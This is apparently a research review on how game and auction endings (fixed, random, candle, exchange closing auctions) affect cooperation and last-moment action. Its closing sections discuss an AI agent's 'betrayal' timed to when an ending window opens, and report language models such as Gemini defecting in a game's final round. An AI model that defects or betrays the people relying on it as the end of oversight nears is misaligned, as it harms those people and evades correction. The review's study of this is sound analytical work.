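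Early experiments with random endings gave mixed results. Roth and Murnighan (1978) found that first-round cooperation rose from 19% to 36% as the continuation probability rose from about 0.1 to 0.9. In their second experiment (1983), first-round cooperation was 18% at the lowest probability, 37% at one half and 29% at the highest. In both experiments, people played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they scored.

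Even a clear increase in cooperation would have had two possible explanations. A higher continuation probability gives players more to lose by defecting, but it also makes the game longer on average, and people may simply cooperate more in longer games. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2004) separated these explanations by adding games of fixed length. 390 students in Los Angeles played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. In half of the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after every round to decide whether the game went on, with a continuation probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, the expected lengths under those probabilities.

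When a die roll decided whether the game continued, players cooperated 9% of the time in one-shot games, 27% at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 38% at 3/4. The table compares the two kinds of ending round by round. All these figures exclude the first three games in each condition, when players were still learning.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
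| Random, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Fixed, four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

In round 1 of the longer games, players expected four rounds under either rule, but they cooperated more when a die decided the ending. By round 4 the gap was much wider, and those who knew the game was about to end cooperated about as little as in a one-shot game. Dal Bó also asked people to estimate the length of randomly ended games, and 93% gave the correct expected number of rounds or a lower one, so overestimating the length can't explain the extra cooperation.

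A further test used two sets of payoffs with critical hazards on either side of 0.5. Payoffs of 65 for mutual cooperation, 100 for defecting against a cooperator and 35 for mutual defection give a critical hazard of 0.46, using the formula from the previous section, (c − d)/(b − d). Payoffs of 75, 100 and 45 give 0.55. At a hazard rate of 0.5, players can therefore sustain cooperation in every round only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of cases with the first set and 19% with the second. The difference is large and in the predicted direction, but mutual cooperation was still uncommon with the second set.

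Cooperation also declined when a die roll decided whether the game continued. At a continuation probability of 3/4, it fell from 46% in round 1 to 31% in round 12, although the chance of another round never changed. The decline could occur even if players judged that chance correctly, because many people answer defection with defection, and the longer a game lasts, the more likely it is that one of the players has already defected.

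### Average cooperation and the last few rounds

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant effect of the ending rule on average cooperation. Each of 80 students played one long game with the same partner throughout. One group knew that the game would last 22 rounds. A second group knew only that it would last at least 22 rounds, and it lasted 28. For the other two groups, the game continued after round 22 and each later round with a fixed probability, which was 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other.

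In these last two groups, the hazard rate was zero for 21 rounds and then jumped to 5/6 in one group and 1/6 in the other. The payoffs give a critical hazard of 0.69, so in theory cooperation could survive the jump to 1/6, but the jump to 5/6 should have made it unravel back to round 1.

The next table splits the 22 rounds that everyone played. Normann and Wallace give the first two columns of percentages, and the third follows from those two columns.

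| Ending | Rounds 1–22 | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, at round 22 | 42% | 44% | 27% |
| Hidden, after round 22 or later | 51% | 49% | 67% |
| Random from round 22, continuation probability 1/6 | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Random from round 22, continuation probability 5/6 | 61% | 62% | 55% |

Cooperation fell significantly in each of the last three rounds only when the end was known. Including those rounds lowers the average by only about 2 percentage points. Three rounds out of 22 could lower it by at most 14 points, even if cooperation went from 100% to zero. Two ending rules can therefore have similar averages but very different effects on the last rounds.

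The lack of a significant difference in averages is also weak evidence that the rules had the same effect. Each group had only ten pairs, and with the known end, the number of cooperative choices per pair ranged from 1 to the maximum of 44. With so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 points.

Experience may explain part of the conflict between Normann and Wallace's results and Dal Bó's. In the first games of Dal Bó's experiment, the cooperation rate was 9 percentage points higher with a continuation probability of 3/4 than with a fixed end after four rounds. By the tenth game the gap had grown to 25 points, mainly because players had learned to defect under the fixed end. Normann and Wallace's students played only one game, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones. Engle-Warnick and Slonim also found no difference among inexperienced players when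 they compared fixed and random endings in trust games, with five rounds on average under both.

A public-goods experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994) gives similar evidence. People decided whether to contribute to a benefit for the whole group without knowing what a contribution would cost the others. They contributed 29% of the time when they met only once and 40% when they met repeatedly with a continuation probability of 0.9. The repeated game's ending wasn't memoryless from the start either, because the random draws began only after 20 guaranteed rounds.

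### Endings that players do not know

An experimenter can also hide the end. Fouraker and Siegel (1963) did this in simulated markets and found some cooperation between two sellers, but none among three. In a later experiment on price competition, Brown Kruse and colleagues found prices above the competitive level but far below the monopoly price.

A hidden ending leaves each player to guess the stopping distribution, and the experimenter does not know the guess. One player may expect the game to stop at a round number, another when the hour is up. Players are also uncertain about one another's guesses. In Normann and Wallace's hidden condition, cooperation rose to 67% in rounds 20 to 22, just as the guaranteed part of the game was running out. Players may have expected many more rounds, or a few pairs may have settled into cooperation late for some other reason. Without a measure of players'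 expectations, we can't infer much from the increase about how people respond to a particular hazard rate.

### Games without separate rounds

In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, a fixed end produced more cooperation than a random one. The 240 participants, mostly students in Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting about six times a second. Each played 23 games, always with a new partner. Games lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds in two of the four groups, and an average of 20 or 60 seconds in the other two. To end games at random, the computer drew an imaginary ball every 0.16 seconds and stopped the game if the ball was white.

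In the longer games, players cooperated 66% of the time with a fixed end and 67% with a random one. In the shorter games, they cooperated more with a fixed end (63%) than with a random one (52%), the reverse of what Dal Bó found in games with separate rounds.

The fixed end still caused a clear end-of-horizon effect. Bigoni and colleagues measured when pairs that had reached mutual cooperation stopped cooperating. In the first six 20-second games, these pairs stopped an average of 7.4 seconds before the end, and in the last five, 3.8 seconds before it. In the 60-second games, the gap shrank from 17.7 seconds to 7.1. Players defected later as they gained experience, whereas players in games with separate rounds learn to defect earlier.

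When a partner can retaliate within a second or two, defecting early gains very little and may lose many seconds of cooperation. There is also no distinct last round from which to start backward induction. Friedman and Oprea (2012) found that players who could react almost instantly cooperated between 81% and 93% of the time in 60-second games with a known end. With only eight moves per game, cooperation was less than half as common.

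None of this explains why a random end should produce less cooperation than a fixed one. The hazard rate in the 20-second games was far below the critical level, since with a reaction time of one second, an expected length of two seconds would have been enough to sustain cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that random lengths made it harder to learn that cooperation pays. Someone who always defects against a cautious cooperator earns 2 points a second until the partner reacts and nothing afterwards. Partners took about 1.6 seconds to react in these games. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point a second throughout, so defection does better only in games shorter than about 3.2 seconds. With a random end and a mean of 20 seconds, about 15% of games are that short. Players who started by defecting therefore sometimes did better than they would have by cooperating, and they were slower to stop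 defecting than players in games with a fixed end.

A fifth group helped to separate the effect of varying game lengths from the effect of not knowing them. These players had games of the same lengths as those with the random 20-second ending, but they knew each length in advance. At the start of a game, 78% of them cooperated, compared with 66% under the random ending. Uncertainty about the length therefore seems to have reduced cooperation.

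The 20-second games with a fixed end had more cooperation, and behavior in them depended more on the clock. A random ending can reduce that dependence without increasing cooperation.

### A constant hazard rate and a predictable opponent

In a game between two people, someone who stops cooperating after several rounds may be reacting to how long the game has lasted or to the partner's behavior. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this ambiguity by replacing the partner with a computer that played the grim strategy. They told the players how the computer would play, including that it would never cooperate again after a player defected.

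The 100 students each played 24 games, four at each of six continuation probabilities: 0.1, 0.25, 0.33, 0.4, 0.67 and 0.7. Cooperating with the computer earned 75 points a round, and the first defection earned 120. After that, defecting earned 30 a round. The critical hazard was therefore (75 − 30)/(120 − 30), or 0.5. A player maximizes the expected score by making the same choice in every round of a game, cooperating if the continuation probability is 0.67 or 0.7 and defecting if it is lower.

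Players were unlikely to misunderstand the rules. The instructions explained, with a worked example, that the chance of another round would stay the same throughout a game. Players had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the computer's strategy and the random ending before starting. In every round, the screen showed the continuation probability and the computer's next move.

Players' first-round choices depended strongly on the continuation probability. When it was 0.1, 9.5% cooperated, and when it was 0.7, 76% did. From earlier experiments in which people played each other, Duffy and colleagues estimate that cooperation among inexperienced players would have risen only from about 46% to 56% over the same range. But few players followed the best policy closely. At a continuation probability of 0.4, more than half cooperated in the first round although defecting was the best choice, and only two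 of the 100 students made the best choice in every round of every game.

Cooperation also fell as the rounds passed. Duffy and colleagues estimated the effect of the round number, controlling for the continuation probability and for whether the player had already defected in that game. Compared with round 1, cooperation was 12 percentage points lower in round 3, about 19 points in round 4 and 17 in round 5. The last two estimates are based on few games, because all players had the same 24 game lengths, of which only four reached round 4 and one reached round 5.

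Many players cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game. A player who starts defecting in what turns out to be the last round collects 120 points instead of 75 and suffers no retaliation. Duffy and colleagues first called this "sniping" and later "end-timing". But at a continuation probability of 0.7, a player who keeps cooperating can expect 250 points over the rest of the game, while one who defects from now on can expect only 190. This 60-point difference is the same in round 4 as in round 1, so reaching round 4 gives the player no new reason to defect.

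### Later results with online workers and longer games

The newest version of *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) adds 149 online workers in the United States, aged 21 to 75, who played the same games as the students. It also adds 101 new students who played in person, with continuation probabilities of up to 0.85 and games of up to 15 rounds.

The main results were similar. Only one online worker and three of the new students made the best choice every time. But the evidence that cooperation declined over the rounds is weaker. Among the online workers, round 5 was the only round in which cooperation was significantly lower than in round 1, by 13 points. Among the new students, cooperation tended to fall over the early rounds, but less clearly than in the first experiment.

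In each of the three groups, between 69% and 78% of people switched from cooperation to lasting defection at least once. But the first group of students switched in only about 12% of their games, which is roughly a fifth of the games that lasted more than one round.

Duffy and colleagues give one new student's full record as an example of end-timing. The next table compares the rounds in which this student first defected with the expected length of the game.

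| Continuation probability | Expected length in rounds | Round of the first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 3, 3 |
| 0.75 | 4.0 | 4, 4, 4 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 5, 5 |
| 0.85 | 6.7 | 6, 6, 7 |

In every game at these probabilities that ended sooner, the student cooperated throughout. The student seems to have worked out the average length correctly and then treated it as a deadline. In one game with a continuation probability of 0.85, the student therefore defected in round 6, but the game lasted until round 15. The student earned 765 points and would have earned 1,125 by cooperating to the end. This single record was chosen as an illustration, so it can't show how common the habit is, but it does show how someone can understand a geometric distribution's mean and still misunderstand its hazard rate.

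### Why people might defect late under a constant hazard

Duffy and colleagues suggest that such players commit a form of the gambler's fallacy, believing that an event becomes more likely because it hasn't happened yet, and so treat a constant hazard rate as a rising one. The mistake would have to be large, because at a continuation probability of 0.7, players would expect to gain from defecting only if they believed that the hazard rate had risen from 0.3 to more than 0.5 for the rest of the game.

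Some of the switches to defection may have been accidental. After one accidental defection against the grim strategy, a player does best to keep defecting, so a slip followed by sensible play looks like end-timing. Of the first 100 students, 52 cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game, a mistake that can never help against this computer. But this mistake became rarer with practice, falling from 8% of games in the first half of the session to 4% in the second, while end-timing rose from 10% to 14%. Duffy and colleagues also found that of the 22 students who switched to defection in five or six games, 15 never made the mistake of cooperating after defecting.

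Scores on a seven-question test of reflective thinking also suggest that many of the late defections were deliberate. High scorers made fewer obvious errors and earned more, yet their cooperation fell further over the rounds, which carelessness alone would not explain. Cooperation was 28 points lower in round 4 than in round 1 among students who scored above four, and 10 points lower among the others.

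Players may instead have doubted that the game could go on indefinitely. Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich (1997) argued that no laboratory can reproduce an endless game, because everyone knows that the experimenter must stop at some point. Someone who believes in a secret last round should cooperate until that round and then defect, which is the best response to a capped geometric schedule. Such a belief could explain some late defections, but it doesn't fit the student in the table very well. After playing a 15-round game, that student still defected in round 4 or 5 of later games, so the student can't have believed that every game was capped at about that point.

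Experience of earlier games may also matter. Mengel, Weidenholzer and Orlandi (2022) found that people cooperate more after playing games that happened to last longer. A player who has seen several games end after two or three rounds may expect the same again, whatever information is on the screen. Duffy and colleagues used the same set of game lengths for all the students, with the order reversed for half of them, so their data offer only a limited test of this.

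Uncertainty about the hazard rate and caution about risk are weaker explanations. A player who is unsure of the hazard rate should lower the estimate after each round survived, as in the models of unknown ending rates, and so become more willing to cooperate. A sufficiently cautious player would defect from the first round instead of waiting. Duffy and colleagues also measured the new students' attitudes to risk and found no connection with end-timing.

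The best current explanation is that some people act as if a constant hazard rate were rising, though how many is unclear. Their behavior doesn't contradict the theorem about memoryless endings, which applies only to players who follow the best policy. A constant hazard rate removes the reason to behave differently late in a run, but some players may still mistakenly believe they have one.

Such mistakes could matter more when people play each other. Romero and Rosokha (2018) and Cooper and Kagel (2023) report that cooperation falls over the rounds of randomly ended games between people. The players may have tried to guess when the game would end, or feared that their partners would act on such a guess. A player who fully understands the hazard rate can still have good reason to defect first if their partner seems likely to treat round 5 as the end.

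### Stakes, beliefs and schedules that nobody has compared

The money at stake was small. Over the 24 games, the first group of students in the robot experiment scored an average of 215 points less than the best policy would have earned. Each point was worth one cent and only a quarter of the games counted for payment, so the average student lost about 54 cents. With so little to lose, some may have gambled on the last round because it was more entertaining than repeating the same choice. The in-person games, played in 2025, had higher stakes, with an average loss of about $3 for a session that paid $26.52. End-timing persisted there, which is some evidence that boredom isn't the whole explanation, but we can't tell from either set of games what people would do with a month's wages at risk.

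A session of about an hour also limits how much players can practice. In the robot experiment, practice reduced some mistakes and increased others. It also shifted the timing of the end effect in opposite directions in games with and without separate rounds. A player's first few games are therefore a poor guide to experienced play. Even the 24th game may be too early to judge, because players who occasionally guess the end correctly are rewarded for the mistake of trying to time it.

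Few of these experiments asked players what they believed about the ending. Dal Bó's check concerned the expected length from the start of a game, but people can estimate that well and still misjudge the chance of another round later on. Gill and Rosokha (2020), in *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, asked players about the strategies they expected others to choose. To separate the gambler's fallacy from a deliberate gamble, an experimenter could stop the game after round 4 and ask how likely a fifth round is. A player who correctly answers 70% and then defects understands the hazard rate and is gambling deliberately.

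None of the experiments above directly compares a gradually rising hazard rate with a constant one. The closest case is Normann and Wallace's group with a continuation probability of 1/6, whose hazard rate jumped from zero to 5/6 at round 22. Cooperation in that group fell from 62% to 48% over the last three rounds, a change that was not statistically significant.

The computer opponent would allow a cleaner test. With the same payoffs, one group would play games that are equally likely to end in any round from 1 to 10, and another would play games with a constant hazard rate and the same mean length of 5.5 rounds. The best policy in the first group is to cooperate through round 8, either cooperate or defect in round 9, and defect in round 10. In the second group, it is to always cooperate. If players in both groups defected at about round 5 or 6, their behaviour would depend on the average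 length and hardly at all on the shape of the stopping distribution.

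## Auctions and stock exchanges that close at a random moment

Economists have compared fixed deadlines with rising hazard rates in auctions, where many bidders hold back until the end. On eBay, an auction closes at a set time, and the highest bidder wins and pays slightly more than the second-highest bid. Bidders can therefore offer their maximum without expecting to pay all of it, but offering it early gives rivals time to respond. Suppose an item is worth $8 to one bidder and $9 to a rival, who has bid $6 and will raise that bid only if outbid. If the first bidder offers $8 a day before the close, the rival raises the bid and wins. The same offer in the last second wins at about $6.25 because the rival has no time to respond.

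Amazon's auctions at the time had almost the same rules, except that each one stayed open until ten minutes had passed without a bid, so rivals always had time to answer a late bid. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, cite an earlier comparison of the two sites that found bids in the last ten minutes of more than half of the eBay auctions, compared with 11% of the Amazon auctions.

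The sites also differed in their goods and customers, so Ariely and colleagues tested both closing rules in a laboratory. Two people bid in each auction, and the item was worth a random amount between $6 and $10 to each of them. Early bidding continued until neither bid again, and then there was one late round. Every late bid went through in one version of the fixed close, while in the other each had a 20% chance of being lost, as can happen on a slow connection. Under the extended close, late bids had the same chance of being lost, and any that got through reopened the early bidding.

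At first, about 40% of bidders bid late under each rule. By the 18th auction, the share had fallen to about 10% under the extended close. Under the fixed close, it had risen to 80% when late bids were safe and to 50% when they had a 20% chance of getting lost. For a single bidder, that risk works like a random ending, since the last chance to bid may never come. It discouraged late bidding but did not eliminate it.

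The timing of the extended close depends on what the bidders do rather than on a random draw, so the close has no stopping distribution in the sense used here. It removes the advantage of bidding last by giving rivals time to respond.

### Candle auctions

An older kind of auction ended when a burning candle went out. *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values* (Füllbrunn, 2009) lists examples from France, England and Italy, some from as early as the 14th century. The flame could go out at any time, but the candle had a limited amount of wax, so these auctions still had a last possible moment.

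*Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2006) compares a candle auction with two other endings. In the experiment, 216 students in Magdeburg each took part in 16 three-bidder auctions. The item was worth between 100 and 200 points to each bidder, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. At every stage, bidders could raise their bids but not lower them. The last column of the table shows when the typical experienced bidder's bid reached roughly what the item was worth to them.

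| Ending | Chance of ending after each stage | Mean number of stages | Stage at which the median bid reached full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed close | 0 for five stages, then 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Coin close | 0 for four stages, then 50%, then 100% | 5.5 | 5 |
| Candle | 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, up to 100% at stage 20 | 5.3 | 1 |

None of the three is memoryless, because each has a known last stage at which the hazard rate reaches 1. The coin close is a jittered deadline with a window of two stages, the narrowest possible. The candle auction has a window of 20 stages, but the last ones hardly matter in practice because only about 3% of such auctions would reach stage 11 and about 1 in 43 million would reach stage 20.

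In theory, bidders should bid their full value at any stage that could be the last. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidding less doesn't reduce the price and might lose an item worth buying. This holds whether the hazard rate is 5% or 50%. If rivals bid in the same way, the best bid is the same at every stage of a candle auction, even though the hazard rate keeps rising. This is one of the problems in which a stationary policy is optimal without a memoryless ending.

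Experienced bidders came fairly close to this prediction. With the fixed close, their median bid stayed below 40% of the item's value until the last stage, then jumped to almost 100%. With the coin close, the jump came one stage earlier, and about three-quarters of experienced bidders placed their final bid at stage 5, compared with fewer than a tenth under the fixed close. The candle auction had no late surge, although only about a third of experienced bidders' bids exactly matched the theory.

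A narrow window of possible closing times has little effect, as the coin close shows. People bid earlier, but they still held back until the first stage at which the auction could end, much as the agent in the earlier calculations betrays as soon as a narrow window opens.

The ending rule had no significant effect on the seller's revenue, the bidders' profits or how often the item went to the person who valued it most. The journal version, *Sudden Termination Auctions* (Füllbrunn and Sadrieh, 2012), calls candle auctions much faster and equally efficient. The three kinds of auction had similar average lengths in the experiment, so candle auctions were faster there in the sense that people made serious bids sooner.

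A small hazard rate may not be enough when an early bid gives away information. Füllbrunn analyses items that are worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a private estimate of their value. An early bid reveals the bidder's estimate, which rivals can use to bid more accurately later. A bidder who hides the estimate loses the item if the auction ends at once, but may win it for less if the auction continues.

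Suppose that the auction ends after its first stage with probability p and otherwise has one more stage. Let R be the profit from winning at the first stage, and k the extra profit at the second stage from having hidden the estimate. For the bidder with the highest estimate, an honest early bid is at least as good as hiding when

pR ≥ (1 − p)k, or p ≥ k/(R + k)

If R is 4 and k is 1, the bidder does better to wait when the chance of an early end is below 20%. Füllbrunn reports that sellers did better with candle auctions than with a fixed close, both in this model and in an experiment.

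### Last-second orders in Hong Kong

Stock exchanges face a similar problem when they set the *closing price*, the official last price of the day, which determines the payouts of many financial contracts. Many exchanges set it with a *call auction*. Traders submit orders for several minutes, and then all trades take place at the single price at which the most shares change hands. Someone who wants to distort this price can place a very large order just before a fixed close, when nobody has time to trade against it.

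Hong Kong's exchange held such auctions from May 2008 to March 2009, with a fixed end at 4:10 p.m. On 9 March 2009, two seconds before the close, a trader placed an order to sell more than 4.7 million shares in the bank HSBC. The price dropped from HK$37 to HK$33, and the next morning it was HK$37.25.

In *Sniping to Manipulate Closing Prices in Call Auctions*, Suen and Wan (2010) looked for a wider pattern in 39 of the exchange's largest companies. They compared the auction period with the year before and the year after, when the exchange set closing prices differently. For each share and day, they checked whether the price changed more in the five seconds before the closing price was set than in four other five-second intervals of the final minute. The table shows how often it did.

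| Largest change came in the last five seconds | Year before | Auction period | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In volume | 12.5% | 22.2% | 15.0% |
| In price | 17.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| In both | 3.3% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Late surges in volume, and in volume and price together, became more common during the auction period. Late price changes alone became less common, so the typical close may have been calmer even though a few were much worse. The periods are also hard to compare because Suen and Wan had to use provisional prices and volumes during the auctions and actual trades at other times.

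Better evidence comes from days when some companies had a clear motive to push a share's closing price down. They had issued contracts tied to the share that could pay out less if it closed lower. During the auction period, each such contract that expired on a given day raised the chance of a price drop in the last five seconds by 6 percentage points. The effect disappeared when the exchange used its other method.

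Large price changes near the close also reversed more during the auction period. Suen and Wan examined the 100 largest price changes over the last ten minutes of the day in each period. With the auctions, about 48% of such a change had reversed by the next morning, compared with 8% in the year before and 11% in the year after. A steady trend cannot easily explain this pattern, because the exchange introduced the auctions and then dropped them.

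None of this shows what a random close would have done. Suen and Wan call the exchange's other method a "random closing procedure", but it took the median of five prices recorded at fixed times, 15 seconds apart. The auction also had wider price limits. Its orders could range from a ninth of the current price to nine times that price, whereas ordinary trading allowed a difference of only about 2.4% for a HK$50 share. Suen and Wan blame the combination of wide limits and a fixed deadline.

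### Why a small risk of an early close changes a trader's timing

Mastrolia and Xu (2024), in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design*, model a call auction with ten steps and one strategic seller, who decides in advance when to submit an order. Other traders' orders arrive at random, and the closing price is the average of the prices in the orders that count. They prove that with a fixed close, waiting never lowers the seller's expected payoff, because the seller can base a later order on more of the other orders. In an example with figures based on Apple's share price in late 2023, a well-informed seller's expected payoff is 2.45 from an order at step 9 and 2.68 from one at step 10.

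Suppose the auction closes after step 9 with probability p and after step 10 otherwise. An order planned for step 10 misses the auction with probability p. For the well-informed seller, waiting for the last step adds about 10% to the payoff, so a risk of roughly 9% would cancel the gain. Mastrolia and Xu found a similar threshold in simulations of a seller who underestimates the share's value. This seller still waits for step 10 at a 7% risk but moves to step 9 at 8%.

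An 8% chance of an early close therefore moves the order one step earlier out of ten, to the first moment the auction can end. The benefit to the market is also small, since the expected squared difference between the closing price and the share's true value falls by about 0.8%.

A 7% chance of an early close reduces this error by about 0.6% even though the seller doesn't act any earlier. The improvement comes from the auctions that close before the seller's order arrives. Better closing prices on real exchanges therefore do not prove that traders have changed their timing. A 50% chance makes the error slightly larger than with a fixed close, because half of the auctions end with fewer orders and the seller's order is again among the last.

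The model has only one strategic trader, so it leaves out the competition between rivals that drives late bidding on eBay. It also has only two possible closing times. At each step in a wider window, a trader would have to weigh the growing risk of missing the close against the value of new information.

### Random closes on real exchanges

Exchanges that randomise the close usually do so within a short window. Mastrolia and Xu mention the London Stock Exchange, which adds a random period of 30 seconds to its opening and closing auctions, and Cboe, whose intraday auctions last a random time of up to 100 milliseconds. If every second of a 30-second window were equally likely to be the last, the hazard rate would be about 3% in the first second and 100% in the thirtieth. A trader who expected to gain more than about 3.4% from one more second of information should still wait when the window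 opens.

Lin, Michayluk and Zou (2023), in *Does Random Auction Ending Curb Stock Price Manipulation?*, studied three stock markets that introduced random endings for their opening and closing auctions. Sudden price shifts at the end of an auction became less likely, and prices became less volatile. Lin and colleagues also had order data for one of the exchanges, and found that traders there changed when they entered, amended and deleted orders. This is more direct evidence of changed behaviour than prices alone can give.

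*How should we ring the closing bell?* (Dyhrberg, Félez-Viñas and colleagues, 2022) covers changes in closing methods at 45 exchanges over 17 years. It uses data on 11,586 shares from 500 trading days before and after each exchange's latest major change. Because the changes came at different times, the researchers could compare exchanges that were changing with exchanges that weren't. They also corrected for the possibility that exchanges adopt closing auctions when they expect to benefit from them.

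A closing auction reduced the estimated probability of manipulation by 8.2 percentage points, about a fifth of its average level. The late-day gap between buying and selling prices, one of the costs of trading, fell by about 16%. Both are effects of introducing an auction, before adding any feature such as a random close.

Twenty-two of the 45 exchanges had a random closing time. Across the whole sample, Dyhrberg and colleagues found that this feature increased trading, reduced the effect of closing trades on prices and helped prices absorb new information faster. But limits on price movements and automatic extensions after large price swings did more, lowering the estimated probability of manipulation by about 9 percentage points compared with an auction without such features.

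Random closing reduced the signs of manipulation in developed markets but seemed to increase them in emerging markets, though usually by less than the closing auction itself had reduced them. Dyhrberg and colleagues suggest that auctions in emerging markets may attract too few orders for random closing to work well.

Together with the candle-auction experiment, these studies are fairly good evidence that a random close can weaken last-moment behaviour even if its hazard rate isn't constant. The laboratory evidence is stronger on cause and effect because only the ending rule varied. The market evidence covers professional traders and large sums, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the random close.

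### Other explanations for calmer closes

Exchanges often change several rules at once. Hong Kong suspended its closing auctions in 2009 and relaunched them in 2016 with new protections against manipulation (Park, Suen and Wan, 2022, *Call auction design and closing price manipulation*). *Callable bull/bear contracts, call auction sessions, and price manipulations* reports that the new version had a random close, price limits, more information for traders and new rules on orders. If manipulation fell afterwards, comparing the old and new auctions could not separate the effect of the random close from the effects of the other changes.

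The 45-exchange study reduces this problem but does not remove it. It examines one major change per exchange, and exchanges usually introduced the random close as part of a new auction. Its estimates for random closing therefore depend on comparing exchanges whose new auctions closed at random with those whose new auctions did not. If the first group also had stricter regulators, for example, their closing auctions might have worked better for that reason. The study also measures manipulation indirectly, from patterns in prices and trading costs, such as a late price jump that reverses the next day.

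Earlier orders can also make prices less accurate. In Mastrolia and Xu's model, a well-informed seller brings the closing price nearer to the true value by waiting, because a later order can use more information. The expected squared error is about 2% lower when this seller acts at step 10 rather than step 1. A seller whose estimate is mistakenly low distorts the price more by waiting. An exchange that discourages all late orders therefore loses some useful ones as well as harmful ones.

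In Hong Kong, too, the auctions with a fixed end may have produced more informative prices on an ordinary day. While the auctions were in use, movements in the overall market accounted for about 64% of the variation in the average share's daily returns, compared with 57% before and 49% after. Suen and Wan take this as a sign that closing prices reflected public information better. The 2008 financial crisis may also have raised the figure, since shares tend to rise and fall together in a crisis.

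Manipulators may also act at a different time. Hong Kong's exchange once planned to keep closing prices within 2% of the price at 4:00 p.m., when the auction began. Suen and Wan warned that traders would then have a reason to manipulate the 4:00 p.m. price instead. A random close could have a similar effect if traders placed their orders just before the window opened. Researchers who looked only at the last few seconds would count this as a success, so they need order records from the whole auction and the trading before it.

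### Why a window of seconds may not work elsewhere

Auction designers usually want people to act earlier, and the risk of a sudden end encourages this. A serious bid in the first stage of a candle auction helps other bidders judge the price, and an early order on an exchange gives others time to trade against it. In the betrayal problem, the same risk encourages the agent to betray earlier, which doesn't help the people who rely on it.

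In a market, other traders also prevent much of the harm. A large sell order 20 seconds before the close may do little damage if they think the price is too low and buy. When an agent works alone, there may be nobody to respond to what it does, or the response may take days. In either case, a harmful act does as much damage earlier as it would later.

The length of the window also matters. A 30-second window can disrupt an order that depends on arriving in the last second, but it makes little difference to a plan that takes an hour, because someone who knows when the window opens can count back from there almost as accurately as from a fixed deadline. A window of seconds may be too short to prevent even a single act that needs no preparation, such as the betrayal in the earlier calculations.

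## Tests of AI agents under deadlines and random endings

The hopping robot of Pardo and colleagues learned to fall at the end only through many practice runs. For time limits that exist just to keep training runs short, Pardo and colleagues recommended that the agent instead estimate its later rewards as if the run had continued, so that it doesn't learn to treat the limit as a real ending. Recent experiments on endings mostly study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude. These models need no practice runs, because an experimenter can describe the ending to them in a sentence.

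### Games of a stated length

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 language models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas and similar games against each other and against fixed strategies such as Tit-for-Tat. The instructions gave the number of rounds, and every prompt showed all the earlier moves.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, more than 54% in every round up to the ninth, and never in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation rate also fell to zero in the last round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at the start and 57% of the time at the end, whereas people in such games usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

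Gemini's sudden drop is a clear end-of-horizon effect, since little besides the round number changes between rounds 9 and 10. Affonso compares it to the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a player builds a reputation and abandons it near the end. Claude's decline is harder to interpret, because some of it may be retaliation against opponents that defected. GPT-5 Nano shows no end effect, but only because it defects from the start. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found a shift towards defection at the end of games, across several models and languages.

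A result for one model may not hold for its successor. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, overall cooperation fell from 50% with GPT-4o mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash.

### Constant hazard rates at three levels

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ended matches at random and told the models the hazard rate, the chance that a match would end after the current round. Their main tournaments had 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases strategies that scored well gained copies while those that scored badly lost them. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the hazard rate and the moves so far. The researchers instructed it to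 maximise its total score and to explain its reasoning before choosing.

Mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points, and mutual defection gave each 1. A player who defected against a cooperator got 5, and the cooperator got 0. The formula for grim players gives a critical hazard of (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The next table compares the expected scores against a grim partner with what the two more advanced models did against all their opponents.

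| Hazard rate | Score for always cooperating | Score for always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini stopped cooperating when the hazard rate rose above the critical level, as the theory predicts. The number of Gemini copies rose from 2 to 16 in that tournament, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game continued.

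GPT-4o mini's rise to 96% may reflect the large share of opening moves in short matches rather than a greater willingness to cooperate when the future is shorter. At a hazard rate of 75%, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, when the opponent has not yet done anything to retaliate against. A player that always opens with cooperation will therefore cooperate at a high rate, even if it answers every defection with another. GPT-4o mini also made only 194 moves in this tournament before it died out.

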